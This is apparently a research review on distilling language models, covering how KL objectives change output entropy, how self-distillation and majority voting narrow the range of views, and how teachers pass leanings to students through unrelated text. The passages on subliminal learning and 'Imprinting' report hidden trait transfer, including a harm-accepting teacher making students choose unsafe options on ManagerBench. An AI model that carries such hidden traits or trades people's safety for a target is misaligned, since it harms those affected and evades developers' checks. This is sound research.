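*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes training on text sampled from the teacher as a single-sample approximation of forward KL, since each sampled token stands in for the teacher's full set of probabilities. Reverse KL needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student generates, so a developer who has only the teacher's text cannot use it.

### Effects on entropy

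Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved that the result in the even student's case is general. When training with forward KL has settled at a minimum,

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average remaining forward KL.

The even student fits this exactly. Its entropy is 1.39 nats, the teacher's is 0.86, and the forward KL between them is 0.53.

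The proof considers scaling the student's raw scores, the numbers that the model turns into probabilities. Multiplying them all by slightly more than 1 makes the student more confident everywhere, and multiplying them by slightly less than 1 makes it less confident. Let g be the student's average score under its own probabilities minus its average score under the teacher's. At a minimum of the loss, neither change can reduce the loss, so g averages to zero over all contexts, where a context is the text before a given token. In any one context, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by the forward KL minus g. Averaging over all contexts gives the equation above.

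This requires only that the student can rescale its final layer, as standard language models can, and that training has reached a point where small changes no longer help. But the equation holds only on average over tokens. In a single context, g can be positive and the student can be narrower than the teacher, as long as it is broader elsewhere, so a student could satisfy the equation and still take only one side on school spending.

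When the training data are sampled texts, the equation predicts that a model's average entropy should equal its average training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two closely matched in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Models that fit the data better therefore have lower entropy, which may help explain why larger models made less diverse claims in Wright and colleagues' study.

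Entropy also fell when the OLMo models went through supervised fine-tuning, even though that is a form of forward KL training. The equation compares a student with its teacher, not with the student before training, and the fine-tuning texts varied less than the pre-training texts. So a student trained on a narrow teacher's answers can have more entropy than the teacher but much less than it had before distillation.

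No such equation holds for reverse KL. One can rewrite it as

reverse KL = −Σ Q(v) log P(v) − H(Q),

where the first part steers the student away from answers the teacher finds unlikely and the second part rewards it for spreading out. The first part usually dominates, so entropy falls. In a small simulated model, Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL raised entropy above the teacher's when the student had too many contexts to fit or when the teacher's probabilities were very diffuse. They saw no average increase with reverse KL in their experiments on real language models.

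The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student and teacher differ appreciably. Both are zero for a perfect copy, and they push the student in almost the same direction when it is close to the teacher on every token, including rare ones. An average KL near zero doesn't guarantee this closeness, because it gives rare tokens so little weight.

### When the student writes the text

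In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The student can then learn from its own mistakes, which would not appear in the teacher's text. Developers usually combine this method with reverse KL, so either could cause a loss of variety.

Forward KL is usually paired with answers written by the teacher, and reverse KL with answers written by the student, because those are the answers each divergence averages over when it compares the models on whole answers. If a developer instead compares the models token by token, either model can write the text under either divergence.

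Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems, using forward or reverse KL on text written by the teacher or the student. They tested all four combinations with each of three larger Qwen3 models as the teacher. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. The student's entropy was higher when it wrote the text than when the teacher did, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of the divergence. Reverse KL was therefore the main cause of the lower entropy in on-policy distillation. The ratio is a rough estimate because each of the twelve combinations had one training run, but the direction was the same for all three teachers.

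In a final test with less randomness in sampling, all twelve students solved between 43.0 and 46.3 percent of the problems, compared with 42.9 percent before distillation. A developer who checks only benchmark accuracy could therefore change how much a student's outputs vary without noticing.

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) compared the token entropy of a Qwen3-8B teacher with that of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. On problems from an American maths competition, 18.5 percent of the tokens in the teacher's answers had an entropy of at least 1 nat. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, the student's figure was 6.8 percent. The two models looked similar at lower levels of entropy, so the student lost entropy mainly where the teacher gave several continuations substantial probability.

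A simulation with 80 possible tokens suggests one reason a student may not reproduce its teacher's spread of views. The student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's distribution was sharply peaked, and about 84 times when it was flatter. When several tokens are plausible, each sample gives a noisy signal about which one to favour, and the student fails to settle on the right mixture.

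Training on student-written text adds a further difficulty for contested questions, because the student may rarely write one of the teacher's views. Suppose the teacher is evenly split between yes and no, but the student opens with "No" only 2 percent of the time. In the version of the method that Jin and colleagues build on, the training reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. A "No" therefore gets a large reward of ln(0.5/0.02), or 3.2, but in eight answers the student has only about a 15 percent chance of writing "No" even once. Comparing the teacher's and student's full probabilities at the opening word would correct the student's probabilities for that word in every answer, but the teacher still could not score an argument that the student never writes.

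Jin and colleagues kept reverse KL and added forward KL on the roughly 15 to 20 percent of tokens where the teacher's entropy was above 0.8 nats. They then measured the share of problems that a student solved at least once in eight attempts. This share was 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively.

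They also tried simply rewarding the student for high entropy. This kept entropy at about the same level as their own method did, but the student's probabilities matched the teacher's less well where the teacher was uncertain, and accuracy was lower on most of the tests. Adding forward KL at a random 20 percent of tokens also gave worse results than adding it where the teacher was uncertain.

The idea suits contested questions, but the threshold of 0.8 is probably too high for them. A teacher split evenly between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and one split 96 to 4 has only 0.17. Unless varied wording adds to the entropy at that point, the method would treat both teachers as certain and apply only reverse KL. A developer would need to lower the threshold or calculate entropy over positions on the question instead of over tokens.

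### When a model is its own teacher

In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher version receives extra information, such as a correct solution, and scores the answers that the student version writes without it. Developers use this method when they have no stronger model to use as the teacher.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show how this can make common answers more common even when all the answers are equally good. The teacher sees a demonstration, usually a correct answer that the student itself wrote. Common kinds of answer supply most of the demonstrations, and a teacher that has just seen one kind of answer gives higher scores to others like it. If d is a demonstration and π₀ the original model, the ideal result of the training is

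π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(E[i(y; d)]/(1 + β)), with i(y; d) = log [π₀(y | d)/π₀(y)].

Here i(y; d) measures how much the demonstration raises the probability of answer y, E averages over demonstrations, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. In ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at the optimum, but here the ratio changes whenever the demonstrations favour one of them.

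Suppose a model gives view A 60 percent of the time and view B 40 percent, and that seeing a demonstration of either view multiplies that view's odds by four. With β at zero, one full round of training multiplies the odds of A by 4^0.6 × 4^−0.4, or about 1.32, and A's share rises to 66 percent. If each trained student becomes the next teacher, the share rises to 76, 86, 95 and 98 percent over the following four rounds, even though A is never rewarded more than B. The factor of four is illustrative, and real systems rarely train to the ideal result in each round, but the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the exact factor.

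Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation against GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage answered correctly at least once in sixteen attempts.

| Model and training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
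|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better first attempts than GRPO, but further attempts added much less. For the Olmo model, the other fifteen attempts added 6.4 points after self-distillation and 22.0 after GRPO.

Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations did not solve the problem. On the science questions, using three correct answers to create three separate teachers left the sixteen-attempt scores almost unchanged. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also designed a puzzle in which a model must find a path through a network of words and can reach the goal by several routes, such as a chain of birds or a chain of fruits. They used increasingly varied demonstrations from other models. The students solved the puzzles well but used few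 different kinds of route, however varied the demonstrations were. A developer who shows a self-distillation teacher one liberal answer and one conservative answer should therefore not assume that the student will keep both.

Self-distillation can also raise entropy. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a student's entropy rose above its teacher's during training on maths problems and stayed there. Their baseline used forward KL, whereas Nicolicioiu and colleagues analysed reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman saw both outcomes in their self-distillation experiments. Reverse KL made entropy collapse on chemistry questions. In longer runs on school maths problems, forward KL was the only setting that ended above the starting entropy. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly.

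Liu and colleagues treat the extra entropy as a fault. They use forward KL on tokens where the student is narrower than the teacher and reverse KL where it is broader. This method and a change in what the teacher sees together improved maths scores by up to 4.3 points over ordinary self-distillation. For contested questions, a rule that aims to match the teacher's entropy makes more sense than one that always pushes entropy up or down. But a student can match the teacher's entropy with the shares of the views reversed, so evaluators would still have to check the share of each view.

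### Why students can be both narrower and broader

Cui and Pei found that training on sampled text made students narrower, but Zucchet and Linderman proved that forward KL, which such training approximates, makes students broader than their teachers. Three differences in what the researchers measured and how the students were trained can explain most of the conflict.

#### Tokens and whole answers

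The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, and most of those tokens affect only the wording. A 500-token essay with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has 150 nats in total. If the teacher is evenly divided between two positions, the choice of position accounts for 0.69 of those nats. If the student always argues for the same side but has 0.01 nats more entropy per token elsewhere, its total entropy is about 4.3 nats, or 3 percent, higher than the teacher's, even though it has lost one of the two positions.

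Nicolicioiu and colleagues found this mismatch in their experiments. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher average token entropy than the GRPO models but solved fewer new questions with repeated attempts. On the word puzzle, token entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version with an added reward for variety, even though the latter produced clearly more varied routes.

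#### One draw each for many questions

Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions about public spending once each, with a 90 percent chance of taking the majority view on each question. About 100 of the 1,000 training examples will then express the minority view. A student that goes through the data only once cannot predict which ones, so its best option is to give the minority view a probability of about 10 percent on every question. One answer per question can therefore teach a student how the teacher's views are split, provided the questions are similar enough for the student to generalize across them.

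If the student trains on the same file many times, it can memorise which answer belongs to which question. It then gives the minority view on 100 questions and the majority view on the other 900, each with near certainty. The overall share of minority answers is still 10 percent, but the student no longer varies its answer to any single question. Zucchet and Linderman's equation still holds if the training file takes the place of the teacher. The file has only one answer to each question, so the entropy of its answers is zero, and the student's entropy approaches zero as it memorises the file.

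Pooling can also make a student less accurate on individual questions. If the teacher is split 50 to 50 on school spending and 95 to 5 on road repairs, a student that treats the two questions as similar will give both a split somewhere in between. Cui and Pei found that the teacher's variation explained only 7 to 14 percent of the differences in their students' variation, which suggests that the students had not learned the split for each question.

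Cui and Pei's own results are also mixed. In a separate experiment, they trained 20 students on the same teacher answers from the same starting weights, and the students varied slightly more than the teacher. Cui and Pei argue that their theorem does not apply here because fixed answers leave the teacher with no entropy during training. They consider the difference negligible, but it shows that training on written answers does not always make the student narrower.

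#### Entropy and the range of opinion

Higher entropy in a student does not necessarily mean that it expresses more views. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, trained a small model on word sequences whose true probabilities they knew, because they had generated each word from the two before it using frequencies from a collection of children's stories. The more evenly the true probabilities were spread, the worse the model learned them. It typically erred by giving probability to words that should never have followed, which raised its entropy above the true level. On ordinary text, OLMo-2 1B likewise matched the 13-billion-parameter version less well where the larger model was more uncertain.

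In theory, a model needs about k times as much capacity to store a choice among k equally likely tokens as to store one certain token, and the vector from which it predicts the next token needs at least 2k dimensions. A choice between two or four positions should therefore be easy to store, since even small language models use vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Capacity is more likely to run out on the wording, where many tokens are plausible at each step. A student could therefore represent the split between yes and no but still produce badly worded arguments for both. It could also lose the split for other reasons, such as too few samples or a reverse KL objective.

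An experiment by Zucchet and colleagues supports soft distillation for questions on which the teacher is divided. When they trained the model on the full true probabilities instead of one sampled word at a time, it learned the spread-out distributions much better but hardly improved on the near-certain ones. A developer with access to a teacher's probabilities might therefore use them on contested questions first and rely on sampled text for questions with a settled answer.

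The result could also depend on how much of the probability vector the developer copies. To save memory, many systems use only the k most likely tokens. Some rescale those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the student no information about tokens outside the list. Others put the remaining probability into one extra category, so the student learns their total probability. Zucchet and Linderman found that this choice changed the student's entropy considerably, and that the direction of the change depended on whether the student or the teacher selected the tokens. A view held 3.9 percent of the time might stay on the list if it always starts with "No". If the teacher starts it with a dozen different tokens, each has only about 0.3 percent and could easily be left out.

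### Evidence from questions with right answers

The questions in these experiments come from mathematics, science exams, biomedical research and artificial puzzles, and nearly all have one or more correct answers. Variety is useful there because it gives a model more chances to find a solution. One success in sixteen attempts earns full credit, so the score is the same whether a student tries an unusual method once or eight times. On the Pew question, the same change would raise the share of answers opposing the spending from 6 percent to 50 percent.

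The opposite error, in which the student spreads probability more widely than its teacher, also has different consequences in maths and on contested questions. In maths, many of the extra steps the student considers are wrong, so researchers have good reason to suppress the extra entropy. On a contested question, some unlikely answers are nonsense, but others are the sincere opinion of a small minority. Neither forward nor reverse KL can distinguish the two, because both use only the teacher's probabilities.

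The sampling arithmetic and the entropy equation apply to any subject, but the measured effects may differ in size. In maths, uncertain tokens often mark a choice of method that the student can revise a few lines later. But an essay that opens with "Yes, because" rarely changes sides, so losing the uncertainty at one word could remove an entire position. The fall from 18.5 to 6.8 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many positions a student would lose.

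The debate-trained student in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* learned from contested topics, but its prompts told it which side to argue, so its results don't show which side it would choose by default. A direct test would use a teacher that takes each position in known proportions. Researchers would train students on one or many sampled answers per question, under forward and reverse KL, and then sort a hundred answers per question from each student by position. They would also need to test questions outside the training set to tell whether a student had learned that opinion is divided or had only memorised the answers to particular questions.

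## Do a teacher's own opinions pass to its students?

A developer can train a student on equal numbers of essays for and against more school spending and still not know which side it will favour when a user asks. The same teacher wrote both sets of essays, and it may also have written the rest of the training data, such as answers to science questions. Several experiments have tested whether such text passes a teacher's leanings to a student without stating them. They measured traits such as attitudes to risk and favourite animals, so they are evidence about political opinions only by analogy.

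### Traits that students pick up from ordinary answers

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad study. Two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered 52,000 everyday prompts not aimed at any particular trait. Three students, the same two models and Llama 2 13B, then trained on each teacher's answers separately.

The students' general performance changed little, but their other traits shifted, sometimes by a lot. After Llama 2 13B trained on the smaller Llama's answers, its score on a test of bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 percent. Some students' answers more than doubled in length. Students did not always become more like their teachers. A student's social bias score could fall even when its teacher's score was higher, so developers can't predict a student's traits by measuring only its teacher.

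Removing a bias from a teacher does not reliably keep it out of the student. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers to ignore misleading cues in a dataset and found that the students often relied on those cues more than the teachers did. The models were small text and image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about whether opinions pass to students.

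Shimabucoro and colleagues also showed that a developer can steer what a student inherits. They drew several answers to each prompt from one or more teachers and trained the student only on the answer that scored best on a chosen trait. This made students' answers up to 116 percent longer, increased the variety of their vocabulary by up to 43 percent, and cut toxicity by up to 40 percent.

The same method could shift positions on a contested question. Suppose a teacher takes the minority side 10 percent of the time. Ten draws will contain at least one minority answer 65 percent of the time, so a developer who kept a minority answer whenever one appeared would raise the minority share to 65 percent. To meet a distributional target, the developer would have to fill a quota for each position, since always keeping the best-scoring answer replaces one slant with another.

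### Correct science answers from teachers with different attitudes to harm

The most direct test of whether unrelated text carries a teacher's leanings is in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with opposite endings for each version. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent risk of injury. One version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to go ahead.

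Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that all three models could answer correctly, and used one correct answer from each model. The training sets contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Three smaller models from different families learned from these answers and then took ManagerBench, a test in which an AI system running an operation must choose between meeting its target and keeping people safe. In one scenario, the system can send a delivery fleet on routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians.

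The table shows the percentage of the time each student chose the safer option. The harm-accepting teacher chose it 24.9 percent of the time, the unmodified teacher 50.6 percent and the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3 percent.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
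| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students' results differed by 15 to 28 points depending on which of the two altered teachers trained them. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds for Qwen2.5 and Granite, the gap ranged from 17 to 28 points. The harm-accepting teacher did not make every student more willing to accept harm, because Ministral and Granite started at or below that teacher's level.

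The effect was much weaker with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap between students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and almost zero for Granite, even though the two Mistral teachers differed by 27 points, close to the 31 points between the two Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests, another safety behaviour, showed no consistent pattern by teacher.

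The experiment tested how a model acts when goals conflict and did not measure political opinions. Tang and Yen also deliberately made their teachers differ. Still, the science answers would have given a developer little reason to expect the students to differ.

#### Where in the text the difference lies

Tang and Yen looked for the tokens where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would have made different choices. These made up about 2 percent of all tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not noticeably reduce it. Finding these tokens requires two versions of the teacher with opposite leanings, which most developers don't have.

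Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the gap, and it could add a new slant. When Ministral, the student initially least likely to avoid harm, rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5, all three students trained on the rewrites chose the safer option 10 to 27 points less often than the untrained Qwen2.5 did.

The teacher didn't even need to write the text. With on-policy distillation, the gap was still 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite.

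Later safety training with preference optimisation raised harm avoidance in every student but did not erase the difference. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 students taught by the harm-accepting teacher chose the safer option 39 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those taught by the unmodified teacher.

### Subliminal learning

*Imprinting* builds on a 2025 result by Cloud and colleagues called *subliminal learning*, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. A teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. A student trained on the rest chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

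In that experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theory suggests why this matters, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

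ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in this sense, whether the training text is numbers, code or recipes. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from a different model, because its weights then don't correspond to the teacher's in the same way.

#### Text that contradicts the teacher

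Gisler and colleagues tested a training set that was closer to balanced. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and another copy trained on the paraphrases. A model judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher, and for eagles 11.1 points higher, than that of students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

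The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that attacked dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. The worry is that, on contested questions, a teacher could write a faithful case against its own position and still pull the student towards that position. Paraphrasing is mechanical, however, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for an opinion might do more to change the student's opinion.

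#### Students from a different model

Later tests mostly confirm that a shared starting model makes a large difference, but they disagree on whether it is necessary.

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models, in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student's skill at counting letters rose from about 27 to as much as 60 percent after it trained on unrelated answers from a better-trained copy of itself. A student from the Nemotron family gained nothing.
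- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

The most systematic test, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), used small models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median rise among them of 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. Transfer through numbers therefore does not require a shared start, but it is far weaker without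 one.

Whether the teacher and student are the same model may matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger between copies of the same model. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison between teacher and student sharply reduced the transfer.

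A teacher's opinions also seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, which fits the large gaps in *Imprinting*. So choosing a student from another family is a partial safeguard at best.

### Training on model text over several generations

A student's answers can become training data for another student, either because a developer reuses them or because they end up on the web. Even a small slant could then grow with each generation.

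In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2's articles became more right-leaning as successive generations trained on their predecessors' output. They first trained GPT-2 on 1,518 human-written news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each generation then wrote a synthetic version of every article, and the next generation trained on those. A classifier labelled 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any of this training, 53.7 percent after training on the balanced human articles, and 67.6 percent by the sixth synthetic generation, after which the share levelled off.

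GPT-2 generated its articles without random sampling, which may have contributed to the result. An earlier study, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), found that biases stayed more stable over repeated training when models sampled randomly than when they searched for the most probable text.

Other experiments suggest that traits don't usually grow from one generation to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as cynicism about human nature or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained each generation on text from the one before, starting again from the original model each time. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it turned into strings of lucky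 emojis.

The exception was preference training that continued from the latest model each round and rewarded its recent answers over the original model's. In this setup, the traits often grew from round to round. A developer who keeps updating one model on comparisons that favour the model's own style therefore has more reason to worry than one who starts afresh each time.

A model's average slant can also shrink while its range of opinion narrows. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained 20 generations of small models on tweets by US senators, using five different mixtures of left and right. Models trained on strongly slanted mixtures drifted towards the centre, those trained on a moderately left-wing mixture became more left-wing, and those trained on a moderately right-wing one became left-wing. Throughout, neutral tweets tended to replace those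 at both extremes. A developer who tracked only the average slant could mistake this loss of views for an improvement.

#### Mixing in human text

Human text helps, but how much depends on its share and slant. On one collection of tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of diversity when models wrote a sixteenth of the newly added text. The loss was larger at an eighth, larger again at a quarter, and levelled off at about half.

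A simple model shows why a small human share may not be enough. Suppose each model writes text that leans b points further to one side than the text it learned from, and that a fraction h of every training set is human text with slant s. Over many generations, the models' slant settles at

s + b/h.

If b is 2 points, the models end up 4 points from the human text when half the training set is human, and 20 points from it when a tenth is human. With no human text, the slant keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. Real drift is less regular, as the senators' tweets show.

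The formula also shows that human text pulls the models towards its own slant, which may differ from the public's. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training sets it examined. In the GPT-2 experiment, a strategy meant to preserve the original human data controlled the slant when that data was balanced, but not when it came only from centrist outlets.

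Training on human text similarly helped limit gender bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between how well a model recognised men's and women's occupations from their biographies. The gap generally grew over generations of training on synthetic text, but stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points when the training text was human.

So far, newer commercial models have made a wider range of claims than older ones. Wright and colleagues present this as evidence against "knowledge collapse", the idea that models will shrink the stock of knowledge in circulation. Developers changed many other things over the same years, so the trend does not show that training on model text is harmless.

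### One teacher with many students

A small slant matters more when hundreds of students share it. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question and a teacher typically moves its student's answers 5 points away from that split. If 100 students each learn from a different teacher, and the teachers' leanings are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel out and the average across students is off by about half a point. If all 100 learn from one teacher and shift alike, the average is off by the full 5 points. Existing models are similar enough that their leanings are related, so using several teachers would help less than this example suggests.

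Reading the training targets can catch open partisanship, but it would not have caught the preferences in Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases, which had passed a strict check for meaning. Using another student as the judge may not help either. Shimabucoro and colleagues had their students compare pairs of answers and found that training a student on another model's text increased its agreement with that model's choices by up to 13.2 percent. A judge distilled from the same teacher could therefore miss a slant it shares with the student.

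Developers can learn more by asking the teacher contested questions directly before using it, but they should also test the student. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference was stated in the documents used to create it.

The design of *Imprinting* also suggests a test for opinions. A developer could train two copies of a student on the same questions, each with correct or balanced answers from a different teacher, and compare the copies on contested questions outside the training set. A difference larger than the variation between random seeds would show that the choice of teacher had affected the student's opinions. If the copies agreed, the developer would still need to compare them with survey data, because both teachers could lean the same way.

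## How are consensus targets built, and what do they leave out?

To avoid passing on one teacher's leanings, a developer can train the student on an answer that represents a whole group. This consensus target turns a contested question into an ordinary training example with one prompt and one answer. Developers can construct the target in several ways, which can produce different answers from the same opinions.

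### Four targets from one set of opinions

The most common answer to the Pew education question is "top priority", with 53.8 percent. A developer who trains a model on this answer needs no other information about the public.

Averaging uses all the answers. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the public's average is 1.62, which rounds to 2, "important but not a top priority". Only 34.0 percent chose that answer, and the majority chose a different one. Averages work best for quantities, such as how many billions to spend, where every value in between is a real option. Even then, if half the public wanted a large increase and half wanted an equally large cut, the average would be no change, which nobody wanted.

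A developer can also look for a statement that most people would endorse, even if it is not their first choice. "More federal spending on education should be at least an important priority" fits the answers of 87.8 percent of the public. "The federal government should spend more on education, even if other things come first" would probably fit about 96 percent. The second gains support by being vaguer about how important the spending is, which is what Pew wanted to know.

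*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a target called *maximum equal approval*. An answer meets this target when the same percentage of people on each side would approve of it as a fair account of their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. People can approve of an answer in this sense without agreeing with it.

Equal approval and wide endorsement can favour different texts. Suppose 95 percent of the people who call education spending a top priority approve of one text, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. A second text gets 70 percent approval from the first group and 68 percent from the other. The first text has more approval overall, at 74 percent against 69, but the second is much closer to equal approval.

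| Construction | Target for the Pew question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | "Top priority" | The other three answers |
| Average | A point between "top priority" and "important" | How far apart people are |
| Widely endorsed statement | "At least an important priority" | Whether education should come first |
| Equal approval | A text that both sides rate about equally | Views that fit neither side |

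### Training a model on its own majority answer

Sometimes the voters are samples from a single model. This is a form of self-distillation that needs no answer key. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, developed a method called CANON, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and software extracts the final answer from each.
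2. The most common final answer wins the vote. From the solutions that reach it, the software picks the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads the problem together with that solution. This copy is the teacher, and it calculates its own probabilities at every token of all 32 solutions, including those that reached other answers.
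4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student sees only the problem, so it has to learn to reason towards the majority answer without the solution in front of it.

On 83 problems from an American maths competition, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 66.0 to 76.5 percent. A teacher given a correct solution raised it to 76.9 percent, so the majority answer was almost as useful as an answer key. The training took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6.4 to 9.8 hours for four reinforcement learning methods that also used no answer key.

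The benefit depended on the majority answer before training. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and sorted them by whether that answer was correct and whether it had at least half the votes.

| Majority answer before training | Results | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with less than half the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
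| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

Confident wrong majorities were rare, but training made them worse. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, studied how such errors can build up in a similar method called CoDA, which takes a new vote at every step using samples from the latest version of the student. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote is more lopsided.

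In one version of CoDA, accuracy on a competition test rose, then fell sharply late in training. The sharp fall did not occur when Guo and colleagues used an answer key to remove problems whose majority answer was wrong. Yet removing them barely changed the final average over five tests, which went from 53.7 to 53.9 percent for one model and from 35.3 to 35.2 percent for a smaller one. Wrong majorities seem to have made training less stable without lowering final accuracy much.

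The full version of CoDA also trains against minority answers. If ℓ is the logarithm of a token's current probability divided by its original probability, the penalty on a token in a minority solution is

log(1 + exp(βℓ)) − log 2,

where β controls its steepness. Guo and colleagues intend this to stop minority answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start. But the penalty is zero when ℓ is zero and negative when ℓ is below zero, so training can also gain by making minority answers rarer than they were. In maths, this mostly suppresses mistakes. On school spending, it would suppress opinions because few samples expressed them.

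#### What a vote measures

Agreement is evidence of correctness in maths because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 6 percent of the time, the right answer will almost always get the most votes among 32 samples. A wrong answer usually wins only when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly.

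A contested question has no right answer for the samples to converge on. If a model gave the four Pew answers in the public's proportions, "top priority" would win nearly nine in ten votes of 32 samples each, and "should not be done" would almost never win. Voting would turn a bare majority into near certainty without adding any evidence that education should come first. Real teacher models do not answer in the public's proportions, so the vote measures only how popular an answer is among the teacher's own samples.

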